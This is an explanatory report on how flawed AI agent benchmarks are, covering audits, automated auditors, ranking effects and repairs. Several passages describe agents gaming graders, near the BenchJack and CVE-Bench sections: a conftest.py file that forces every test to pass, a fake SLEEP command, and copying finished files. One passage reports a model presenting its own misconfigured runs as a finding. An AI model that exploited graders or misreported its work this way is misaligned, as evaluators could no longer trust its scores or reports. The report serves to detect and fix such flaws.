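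The audit is a pilot in which one person scored each paper once, and some decisions were close. SWE-bench got 0 for its harness because the paper tested models without one. Another auditor might have marked that category as not applicable, which would have raised the paper's score to 0.25. The audit covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it can't show how much AI companies disclose when they report benchmark results.

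## How many agentic benchmarks are flawed, and do the flaws change the rankings?

Zhu and colleagues audited ten agentic benchmarks in 2025. Seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity, so at least four had both. All ten had shortcomings in how their developers reported results.

The researchers started with 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won awards at academic conferences. They picked ten of the open-source ones, favouring popular benchmarks while covering every type of ability. The result is weak evidence about agentic benchmarks in general, but good evidence about prominent ones. Even if the seven they left out had no flaws in outcome validity, 41% of the 17 would still have them.

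The tally doesn't show how much the flaws matter. It counts WebArena's error of a few points the same as SWE-Lancer's flaw, which could give an agent a perfect score without doing any work. Some checklist items also cover good practices, such as measuring how much of the code the tests exercise, rather than errors.

### A survey of 168 benchmarks

Counting the bad tasks within each benchmark gives a better idea of how flawed the benchmarks are. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026; not the Wang who led the BenchJack audit) describes a system for this, Auto Benchmark Audit. An agent running Claude Opus 4.7 reads a task's instructions, files, reference answer and tests, and lists any faults with evidence for each.

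The agent rates each fault as if five experienced developers had been given the instructions but couldn't see the tests. A fault is minor if a competent developer could work out what the tests require, but only with some effort, and others might reasonably choose an interpretation that fails. It is major if no amount of expertise would make up for the missing information, or if the tests check the wrong thing.

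Some of the 168 benchmarks appeared in at least two of five recent launch reports from AI companies. The others came from papers accepted in 2025 to the datasets and benchmarks section of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The audit covered 34,285 tasks and found major faults in 25.7% of them and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

Most of these tasks aren't agentic, and the agentic and coding benchmarks did better than average:

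| Benchmarks | Tasks audited | With a major fault | With only minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |
| Safety and alignment (22) | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medical (17) | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Agentic and tool use (23) | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Coding (24) | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| *Individual benchmarks* | | | |
| Toolathlon | 108 | 40.7% | 43.5% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 | 16.3% | 20.3% |
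| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 11.6% | 19.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 5.6% | 21.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4.2% | 7.2% |
| τ²-bench (telecom) | 114 | 0% | 4.4% |

The 25.7% figure is therefore the wrong one to quote about agents. The rate of major faults also varies widely between benchmarks, from zero in τ²-bench's telecom tasks to 41% in Toolathlon, which tests agents on long tasks with many software tools.

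The auditing agent sometimes reports faults that aren't real and misses ones that are. People reviewed 56 of the major faults it reported and agreed fully with 73%, or 91% if partial agreement counts. If only 73% of the flagged tasks really had a major fault, the overall rate would fall from 25.7% to about 19%. This correction is rough, because the reviewed faults came from 12 well-known benchmarks and a task with several reported major faults still counts if only one of them is real.

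The agent also seems to miss many flawed tasks. It found major faults in 21 SWE-bench Verified tasks, but OpenAI's engineers had judged 82 to be flawed after checking only part of the benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro it found 85, compared with 200 and 249 in OpenAI's two counts. One reason is that the agent read only the tasks themselves. When it could also read the records of other agents' attempts, the share of tasks in which it found major faults rose by an average of 8.5 percentage points across eight benchmarks. People who checked 25 of the major faults it found this way in SWE-bench Verified agreed fully with 92% of them.

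### How well do models and experts agree?

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares model auditors with human experts on two scientific benchmarks. Its system, BenchGuard, uses a model to check the parts of a task against each other. It sorts defects into four categories (reference solution, grader, instructions and environment) and 14 subcategories.

The first benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, has 102 data-analysis tasks. Its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed the tasks over several rounds, but the audit still found one defect in each of 12 tasks, and the creators confirmed all 12. In one task, the instructions name one data file and the reference solution reads another. Another task requires the agent to list drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a string of characters. The grader checks for the drugs' ordinary names, so an agent that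 follows the instructions fails.

For the second benchmark, BixBench, independent experts had already revised 17 of 50 bioinformatics tasks. Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 issues and checked whether five models could find them. Together the models identified 20 of the 24 exactly, and the best single model identified 13.

The combined result includes every finding from any of the five models, 383 in total with duplicates. Counting only issues that at least three models found reduced the matches from 20 to 11. Model auditors are therefore a cheap way to decide where people should look (this audit cost under $15), but the raw number of findings is a poor estimate of the number of defects.

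The experts also missed defects. One reference solution silently removes two samples from the data, a step the instructions don't mention. All five models noticed this, but the expert revisions didn't fix it. An expert audit is therefore an imperfect standard for judging a model's audit, because some findings that look like false alarms are real defects.

### Terminal-Bench 2.0, reviewed again and again

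Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows how much the number of reported flaws depends on who reviews a benchmark and what they count as a flaw. Its developers spent an average of three hours of human review on each of the 89 tasks before release. They also had an agent try to cheat on every task.

An outside researcher then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well each task's tests covered its instructions, on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave 15 tasks a rating of 3 or lower. The researcher confirmed problems in ten of these, disagreed about two, and didn't have the expertise to judge the other three.

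In one confirmed case, the agent has to find lost changes to a website in the project's history and merge them back in. The finished files were in another folder, and the tests checked only file contents, so an agent could pass by copying the finished files. In a false alarm, Claude flagged a task about extracting moves from a video because it accepted 90% accuracy, although the instructions state that threshold. The maintainers later repaired the video task because agents had to download the video from YouTube.

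Buchanan and colleagues report that, of the 28 tasks in the official repair, 16 had instructions that disagreed with the tests, 12 relied on outside software or data that had changed since release, and eight had a faulty environment. Some tasks had more than one problem. Reviewers could not have caught the outside changes before release, but 20 of the 28 tasks had at least one of the other two problems, so the original review missed faults in about 22% of the benchmark's tasks.

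Buchanan and colleagues used agents to help find these faults. Measured against the final list of repairs, the agents had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%, which works out to 35 flagged tasks, including 20 of the 28 on the list. These figures probably overstate the agents' accuracy, because the maintainers had used the agents' findings to help make the list.

The official list wasn't complete either. Auto Benchmark Audit reported major faults in seven tasks outside it, and Wang and colleagues confirmed them in six after reviewing them by hand. The same 89 tasks have therefore produced very different counts:

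| Audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 | What it counted | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Auto Benchmark Audit, reading only the task | Major faults | 5 |
| Outside researcher with Claude Opus 4.5 | Weak tests, confirmed by the researcher | 10 |
| Auto Benchmark Audit, reading only the task | Major or minor faults | 24 |
| Official repair | Anything the maintainers fixed | 28 |
| Official repair, plus the six confirmed extras | Either of the above | 34 |

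Anyone could truthfully say that 6% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 was broken, or that 38% was.

### What counts as a flaw

After the maintainers repaired the 28 faults, five tasks accounted for most of the change in pass rates. In one of them, an agent has to write a single file that works as a program in both C and Python. The test required the folder to contain only that file, but the instructions didn't say so. An agent that compiled its program to try it out and left the result there would fail. Once the maintainers fixed the test, the average pass rate on that task rose from 5% to 80%.

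Many other repairs made little difference to pass rates. In eight tasks, the only problem was that something outside the benchmark had changed, and the average pass rate on these was 45% before the repair and 40% afterwards. The outside changes had broken the reference solutions, which the maintainers need for checking a task, but agents had mostly found ways around them.

The audited tasks are rarely a random sample, which is another reason for caution. Auditors mostly choose famous benchmarks, and some look only at tasks that agents fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. Buchanan and colleagues did use a random sample, of 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection that draws on 29 benchmarks. Auditing agents flagged 14 of the tasks, and people reviewed all 34. The reviewers confirmed defects in 12 of the flagged tasks and found further defects that the agents had missed,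 so at least 35% of the tasks were defective. Some of these defects probably arose when developers converted the tasks to a shared format, so the rate in the original benchmarks may be lower.

In Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*, project lead Ryan Marten writes that "huge portions" of the tasks in popular agent benchmarks are subtly broken. Marten gives no figure and is introducing tools for maintaining benchmarks, but the audits broadly support the statement. Typically, 10% to 40% of the tasks in a well-known agentic benchmark seem to have some fault. A smaller share have a fault that decides whether a capable agent passes, and only reruns or repairs can measure that share.

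A benchmark with that many faults can still be useful. If 30% of the tasks are uninformative, the other 70% may still separate a good agent from a bad one. Its usefulness depends on whether someone wants to know an agent's actual success rate, which of two agents is better, or how fast agents are improving.

### Corrected scores can go up or down

Repairing 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks raised the average pass rate on those tasks from about 35% to 48% across the agents that Buchanan and colleagues tested. The average over all 89 tasks rose by about 4 points, and more than 3 of those points came from the five most affected tasks. The repairs also removed some undeserved passes. On one task, the grader had no correct answer to compare with because the setup was broken, and the pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the maintainers fixed it.

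In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified because its tests were too weak, so their corrections could only lower scores. They had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task, then ran these on the reference solution and the agents' submitted solutions. When an agent's solution behaved differently from the reference, two of the researchers read the code to decide whether the original tests had missed something.

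For example, in one task the agent must make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing data. The original test leaves out values from both variables at once, while the extra test leaves them out of only one. An IBM agent's solution passed the original test but crashed on the extra one.

Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. They also found that the software that reads test results sometimes made mistakes, such as treating a comment as the name of a test. Together, these problems let through 169 wrong solutions from 45 agents, an average of fewer than four per agent. No agent's score fell by more than 1.6 points.

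False passes on SWE-bench Verified could still be common. The method works only on tasks that at least one agent has solved, and it finds an error only if GPT-4o generates a test that exposes it. It also doesn't detect correct solutions that the tests reject, which later audits found to be the bigger problem.

Wang and colleagues corrected scores more simply, by dropping every task with a major or minor fault. This raised the average score by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The faults probably lowered scores by less than this. Dropping a task assumes that an agent would do as well on a fair version of it as on the rest of the benchmark, but flagged tasks may also be harder. After the official repair of Terminal-Bench, agents still failed about half their attempts at the repaired tasks. The repair raised scores by less than half as much as dropping tasks did,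 although the two studies used different agents and flagged different tasks.

The corrected score also depends on how people repair the tasks. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, published its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 before the official one. Where the instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai changed the instructions to state what the tests checked for. The official maintainers more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues point out that Z.ai's method gives the agent part of the answer.

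### Two results about rankings that seem to conflict

Buchanan and colleagues found that the repair barely changed the order of the agents they tested. Yu and colleagues found that their stronger tests changed 24% of the positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The apparent conflict comes mostly from different ways of counting.

Buchanan and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. With no ties, it is

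ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents and d is how many places each one moved. For 19 agents, the result was 0.958, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.881 to 0.979. Working backwards, the squared moves must add up to about 48, which makes the typical move about 1.6 places. No agent moved more than three.

Yu and colleagues counted every change in position, however small its cause. Amazon's agent had led one called devlo by 55.0% to 54.2%, but both fell to 53.6% and now share first place. Most of the other changes also involved ties that formed or broke. An agent fell behind one it had been beating in only two cases, where the leads had been two tasks and one task. The rank correlation between the agents' order in the two published tables is about 0.999. By that measure, which made Terminal-Bench look stable, the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard was even more stable.

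The 24% still shows how little separates neighbouring agents on a leaderboard. But repeated runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified can differ by several percentage points, so a lead of one or two tasks was already meaningless before the correction.

Auto Benchmark Audit produced larger moves. Wang and colleagues recalculated the public leaderboards without the flagged tasks and published the new top 15 for two benchmarks:

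| Correction | Agents | Change in score | Change in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 19 | About +4 points on average, at most +12.1 | Up to 3 places |
| Stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified (Yu and colleagues) | 45 | Between 0 and −1.6 points | Up to 2 places |
| Flagged tasks dropped from SWE-bench Verified | New top 15 | +10.7 to +13.2 points | Up to 8 places, top three unchanged |
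| Flagged tasks dropped from Terminal-Bench 2.0 | New top 15 | +5.7 to +14.8 points | Up to 7 places, leader unchanged |

Agents moved eight places on SWE-bench Verified because their scores were close. Before the correction, the agents in 4th to 15th place were within 2.6 points of each other. The new scores imply that Wang and colleagues dropped about 100 tasks. One agent had solved about 34 of these and fell eight places, while another had solved about 22 and rose eight. When Wang and colleagues dropped only the tasks with major faults, no agent in the top 15 moved more than four places.

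Some ranking changes on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are harder to dismiss. The agent ForgeCode led another agent, Terminus-KIRA, by 81.8% to 74.7% when both used Claude Opus 4.6. Without the tasks that the audit flagged as faulty, Terminus-KIRA was slightly ahead, at 88.4% to 88.2%. The scores alone don't show whether ForgeCode was better at guessing what the tests required or passed those tasks for reasons that deserve less credit.

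### When to expect a different order

A correction reverses the order of two agents only if it shifts their scores relative to each other by more than the gap between them. The 19 agents in Buchanan and colleagues' comparison included both small open models and some of the best models available at the time. Most pairs were therefore too far apart for any reasonable repair to reverse them, which pushes the rank correlation towards 1. The same repairs would probably give a lower correlation in a comparison of only the best few agents. The correlation of 0.958 is good evidence that Terminal-Bench 2.0 could separate strong agents from weak ones, but much weaker evidence about which of two leading models is better.

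Faults often affect agents unevenly. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness gained over 7 points more from the repair than its old score would predict, and rose three places. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable didn't help agents that could rarely solve hard tasks, and the stricter tests could still fail solutions that the old tests would have accepted.

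A flaw can affect only one company's models. The outside researcher's audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 found a task about "stealing" a neural network's weights, which triggered OpenAI's content filter and kept its model from attempting it. One task is worth only 1.1 points out of 100, but two models ranked next to each other can differ by that little. Z.ai likewise found that changing only the environments, mostly so that they would run properly in Claude Code, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

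Although the repair to Terminal-Bench 2.0 hardly changed the overall ranking, it could erase a lead of 3 points, but almost certainly not one of 20.

### Trends over time

None of these studies directly tested whether corrections change the apparent speed of progress. Someone would have to rerun several years' worth of models on repaired tasks. The Terminal-Bench comparison provides some indirect evidence, because Buchanan and colleagues fitted a line to the scores of their 19 agents:

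score on version 2.1 ≈ 2.1 + 1.04 × score on version 2.0

On this line, a rise from 40% to 70% on the old version corresponds to one from 43.7% to 74.9% on the new version, or 31 points instead of 30. The repair would therefore hardly change a trend in scores over time. But the models all came out within about half a year, so the fit shows how the repair affected weaker and stronger agents of the same period, and it may not hold for older and newer agents.

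Impossible tasks don't necessarily hide early progress either. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's tasks are impossible and the rest are fair. An agent that solves 40% of the fair tasks scores 32%, and one that solves 80% scores 64%, so the score still doubles. But once agents can solve every fair task, the score stops at 80%, so a plateau on an old benchmark is poor evidence that models have stopped improving.

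Trends are less reliable when the errors change over time. A benchmark exaggerates progress if newer models have seen more of the answers in training, and understates it if changes in outside software make tasks harder. Switching to a repaired version partway through a series can also raise scores without any improvement in the agents. Based on the fitted line, an agent that scored 70% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 would score about 75% on version 2.1.

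## Does a high score predict useful work?

A benchmark with fair tasks and an accurate grader can still lack construct validity, because success on its tasks may not carry over to a buyer's own work. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model's results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer software, as efficiency gains "in real knowledge-work tasks". The model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures may not show how much time an office would save, even if they are accurate.

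### What benchmark tasks leave out

Benchmark developers tend to choose tasks that a program can grade, such as τ-bench's database changes. Much professional work has no single correct end state, and two good reports on the same market might share almost no sentences. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise argues that agents have made progress on research tasks with easily verified results, but that researchers often can't tell right away whether they have succeeded, and may have to backtrack or try something unconventional.

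An agent taking a test usually can't ask what the client meant, so test developers try to put everything it needs into the instructions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three benchmarks of professional work. In all three, the agent gets one prompt and submits one set of results, whereas people at work go back and forth to settle goals and get feedback. The tasks also leave out a company's policies, processes and strategy.

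A programmer's colleagues also expect a fix to suit the rest of the project and be readable enough for others to maintain, but tests check only what the code does.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results from SWE-bench Verified with the judgments of people who run the software projects it draws on. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 code changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The models ranged from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

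The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They either accepted each change or requested revisions and gave a reason. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, so the agents faced a lower standard than a human contributor would.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all of them at the time. Some of these rejections were a matter of taste, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. METR therefore treated 68% as the practical maximum and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%.

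After that adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, a model's adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below its benchmark score. Before the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, which implies that maintainers accepted about 37% of the passing changes.

The human baseline is a weak point because it rests on only 47 fixes. A 95% confidence interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap remains across that range, but the adjusted share that maintainers would turn down varies from about a third to just over half, so "half" is a rough figure.

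The maintainers' reasons fell into three main groups: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the problem. Only poor code quality is purely a gap in construct validity, because the tests were never meant to judge style. In the other two, code that didn't work passed the tests, which is a flaw in the grader.

The reasons also show progress that the tests miss. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code by this standard than the Anthropic models.

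METR does not conclude that the agents could not write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise the code after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any code that failed the tests. It found an exception in only one of the 27 tasks it checked, but other audits of SWE-bench Verified found many overly strict tests, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

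There is much less evidence that the gap is growing. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but when METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current models.

### One employer's standards

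Epoch AI tested newer models on work its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Staff graded the work by hand, using the checklist that Epoch would apply to an employee. A model's score is the share of items it satisfies, and 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

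OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two are nearly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. A buyer comparing them by the index would not have seen this difference.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round, in October, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, and they were also close on the index. The index therefore matched the result at the top in October but not in November.

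A score of 65% doesn't mean that the model saves 65% of the labour. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that the items a model satisfies may be the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone would have to notice that mistake before any of the work was useful.

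The test has only 11 tasks and reflects the needs of one employer. Failing one task completely can lower a model's average by 9 points, so a 17-point gap could come from a few tasks. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart in one try. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models can do, models will always look unready on the tasks that remain.

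Another test of professional work ranked the same two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, although the model did badly at software engineering. Both results could be right, since chip designers and research institutes may need different models.

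### Benchmarks with professional tasks

Some developers have tried to make scores better predict useful work by basing their tasks on paid work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built GDPval at OpenAI to cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks, such as preparing a price quote for a medical equipment customer. Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie, which allows for many good answers.

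Brand and Burnham compared GDPval with two other benchmarks of professional work. The scores are the best as of February 2026:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Origin | Written by experts | Written by experts and made harder for models | Completed freelance projects |
| Typical work | Research and writing | Banking, consulting and law | Design, video and other media |
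| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | Experts | A language model with a checklist | Experts |
| Top score | 74%, counting ties | 30% | 4% |

Much of the difference between scores such as the 74% and the 4% comes from the choice of tasks. APEX-Agents gives agents a messy set of files, many of them irrelevant, while GDPval supplies only what they need. The Remote Labor Index favours visual work, which models were weak at when it was run, and its agents did not have common programs such as Photoshop. Someone citing only one score could have argued that AI was about to take over professional work, or that it was nearly useless.

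GDPval uses human judges, but its tasks are self-contained, so it doesn't measure a whole job. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about whether the judges think like paying customers or respond to superficial polish. About 5% of the tasks ask for a forecast or analysis from a date that has now passed, so an agent with web access may be able to look up what happened.

These scores can change quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result on the Remote Labor Index has reached 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release. The newer agents also had better harnesses, so better models account for only part of the rise.

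### Do different benchmarks measure a shared ability?

The best argument for taking scores seriously is that results on very different benchmarks tend to improve together. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 led on both APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, and it beat GPT-5.2 on another organisation's version of GDPval. So the same model was ahead in legal analysis, media production and general office work. That would be surprising if each benchmark measured only its own quirks.

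Specialised abilities still matter when models have similar overall scores. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A software company that chose the model with the higher overall score would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

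A rise in many scores over time is also weaker evidence than it looks. Two unrelated abilities will both improve from year to year if companies work on both, just as children's height and vocabulary increase together. Comparing models released around the same time avoids this problem, but the differences between those models are often small.

Even a strong correlation between benchmark scores would not show that high scores predict useful work. Most benchmarks have clear instructions, a single submission and no colleagues, so their scores could correlate partly because they reward skill at well-specified tasks. Testing whether that skill carries over to ordinary work requires measuring ordinary work directly.

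### What a buyer can learn from a score

There is little direct evidence that benchmark scores predict productivity. METR reports that in its early 2025 experiment, AI tools slowed down open-source developers even though the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. The tools have changed greatly since then, so the result is a poor guide to current models, but it shows that AI tools can slow developers down even when models have respectable scores.

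A simple calculation shows how. Suppose a task takes a person t minutes, checking the agent's attempt takes c minutes, and the attempt is usable with probability p. If the person starts again whenever the attempt is unusable, the average time with the agent is

c + (1 − p)t

An agent saves time on average only if checking its work takes less than p times as long as doing the task yourself, where p is the chance that the work is acceptable. For a one-hour task, a buyer who takes a 60% benchmark score as p would expect to save time if checking takes less than 36 minutes. If only half of the passing work is acceptable, p is 30% and the limit is 18 minutes. The calculation leaves out the time spent writing instructions, and it counts attempts that need only a small correction as complete failures. But it shows that the value of an agent depends on how quickly someone can check its work, which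 a benchmark score doesn't measure.

AI use seems to be growing along with scores. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. This may be because models with higher scores are more useful, but lower prices or better products could also explain it. Brand and Burnham expect progress on benchmarks of professional work to go along with real usefulness, mainly in helping with separate tasks rather than replacing whole jobs.

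A benchmark score is most useful to a buyer for drawing up a shortlist. A large lead on tasks like the buyer's own is a good reason to try a model first. A low score is a warning, but it may reflect a poor harness. On the original Remote Labor Index, for example, agents had an hour for projects that took people an average of 29 hours.

Agents may perform differently on unfamiliar, private material than on public benchmarks. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on code licensed from companies. The tasks include work on billing and taxes, and agents also have to follow each company's own rules. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate, at 38.8%, but with only ten tasks, that figure is too uncertain to predict results at another company.

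The buyer can then test the shortlisted models on actual work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* recommends choosing tasks that people do regularly and repeating the test as models improve. When Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried this in February 2026, AI failed every task. By October, Epoch had partly automated its production of basic charts.

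## Can flawed benchmarks be repaired or replaced?

OpenAI first tried to repair SWE-bench, then recommended a replacement. It later found many broken tasks in both the repaired version and the replacement. People had reviewed both sets of tasks before release, so careful reading evidently isn't enough to catch broken tasks.

Researchers have also tried checklists, automated attacks, regular updates, newly written tasks, secret tasks and expert graders. Each removes some kinds of flaw and leaves others, and some interfere with each other.

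### Checklists and test runs

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues used to audit ten benchmarks, has three parts. The items on task validity cover the agent's tools, its environment and how developers built the task. For example, developers should state which version of each tool the agent has, clear anything left over from the previous task, and prove that the task can be solved by writing a program that solves it.

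The items on outcome validity depend on what the agent produces. If the grader looks for a phrase in a reply, an agent shouldn't be able to pass by listing every possible answer. If the agent changes a database or a website, the grader has to accept every end state that counts as success and detect damage elsewhere. The last part covers reporting, because some faults are unavoidable. Developers should disclose those faults, estimate their effect on scores and report statistical uncertainty. For eight of the ten benchmarks, developers didn't acknowledge weaknesses in the design or implementation.

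Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications through real security holes. In one kind of attack, the agent adds a command to a website's database query so that the database pauses if a guess about its contents is right. The agent then times the reply to check the guess. The grader looked for the pause command, `SLEEP`, in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This flaw inflated results by 32.5%.

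In another attack, the agent has to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted the server, and agents could do that directly because they were on the same network. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious when agents kept passing in trial runs. Blocking the direct route lowered success rates by 10%. Together, the repairs removed 33 percentage points of overestimation, which security experts confirmed. The fake pauses could account for nearly all of it.

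The researchers found the second fault by running the test and looking at an odd result. Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, recommend looking for such faults deliberately, by testing the grader before testing any models. In their example, a physics lab wants an agent to analyse graphene samples by fitting curves to the peaks in a spectrum. PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of the guide, reports that a script that read off the height of each peak without fitting anything got the final ratio right on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks, so the revised grader also checks the fitted values for each peak.

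They also read the records of the models' attempts. One model, gpt-oss-120b, failed 13 of its 24 trials. It produced no results file in 11 of those and fitted the curves wrongly in the other two. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model was bad at fitting curves.

*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink et al., 2026) similarly recommends control submissions, whose correct grades the developers already know. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, uses a simple version. Agents receive a program that they can run but not read, and have to write a new one that behaves the same way. Every test must pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. This catches tests that accept anything, but a test that meets both conditions can still reject a correct program that differs from the original in some unimportant way. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* has 50 new tasks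 in the same format, with added controls for fairness, duplicated tests and cheating.

### Attacking a benchmark and patching it

A checklist covers only the faults its writers thought of, and someone has to work through it again for every new version of a benchmark. Wang and colleagues, who built the automated attacker BenchJack, wrote a security checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions and then tried to automate repairs as well. BenchJack attacks a benchmark, a second coding agent patches the flaws it used, and BenchJack attacks the patched version. The loop ends when BenchJack can't find a working exploit or the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

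One round of patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but another BenchJack attack found new ones. Only four benchmarks had become much harder to exploit: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. Within three rounds, the share of their tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

The patches failed to secure SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. SWE-bench Verified runs an agent's code in the same container as the tests. Before grading, it restores the official test files but leaves any new files the agent added. The testing tool automatically loads a file called `conftest.py`, so an agent can add one with nine lines of code that change every result to a pass. A patch can remove that file, but the agent's code still runs alongside the tests and can interfere in other ways. Wang and colleagues call such flaws "design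 choices to be undone". Terminal-Bench has since undone one such choice by moving its grader to a separate container.

It isn't obvious in advance which benchmarks patching can fix. Wang and colleagues had traced the exploits on SWE-Bench Pro to poor isolation and reliance on output that the agent could alter. The two benchmarks where patching failed had the same kinds of flaws.

A result of zero also means only that BenchJack found no way to cheat, and Zheng and colleagues had already shown that its scan can miss flaws. The loop is designed to stop cheating, so it won't repair a test that rejects honest work. Even if no agent could cheat on SWE-Bench Pro, hundreds of its tasks might still have unfair tests.

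### Treating a benchmark as software

Since no review finds everything, some maintainers, such as Terminal-Bench's, plan for repairs after release and number each version.

To update old scores, evaluators have to rerun agents if maintainers changed the instructions, tools or environment, because the agents might have acted differently. If maintainers changed only the grader, evaluators can regrade saved work, which is much cheaper. Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of about $1.84 per trial for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, while Liu regraded the leaderboard's airline trials from the published records.

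Regrading can introduce errors of its own, as Liu found with τ²-bench, and readers may compare scores from different versions without noticing.

Someone also has to make the corrections. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard kept showing uncorrected scores for weeks after its maintainers had confirmed an error.

### New tasks: the case of DeepSWE

Developers can avoid some inherited flaws by writing tasks from scratch. Datacurve, the startup that audited SWE-Bench Pro, did this for its benchmark DeepSWE (unrelated to the coding model DeepSWE-preview). According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 long programming tasks set in 91 active open-source projects and five programming languages. The projects never received the solutions, so there is no published fix for an agent to copy or a model to have memorised. Agents work without internet access.

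Datacurve also wrote the graders by hand. Unlike tests inherited from an old fix, they check what the finished software does, so an agent can organise its code in any way that works.

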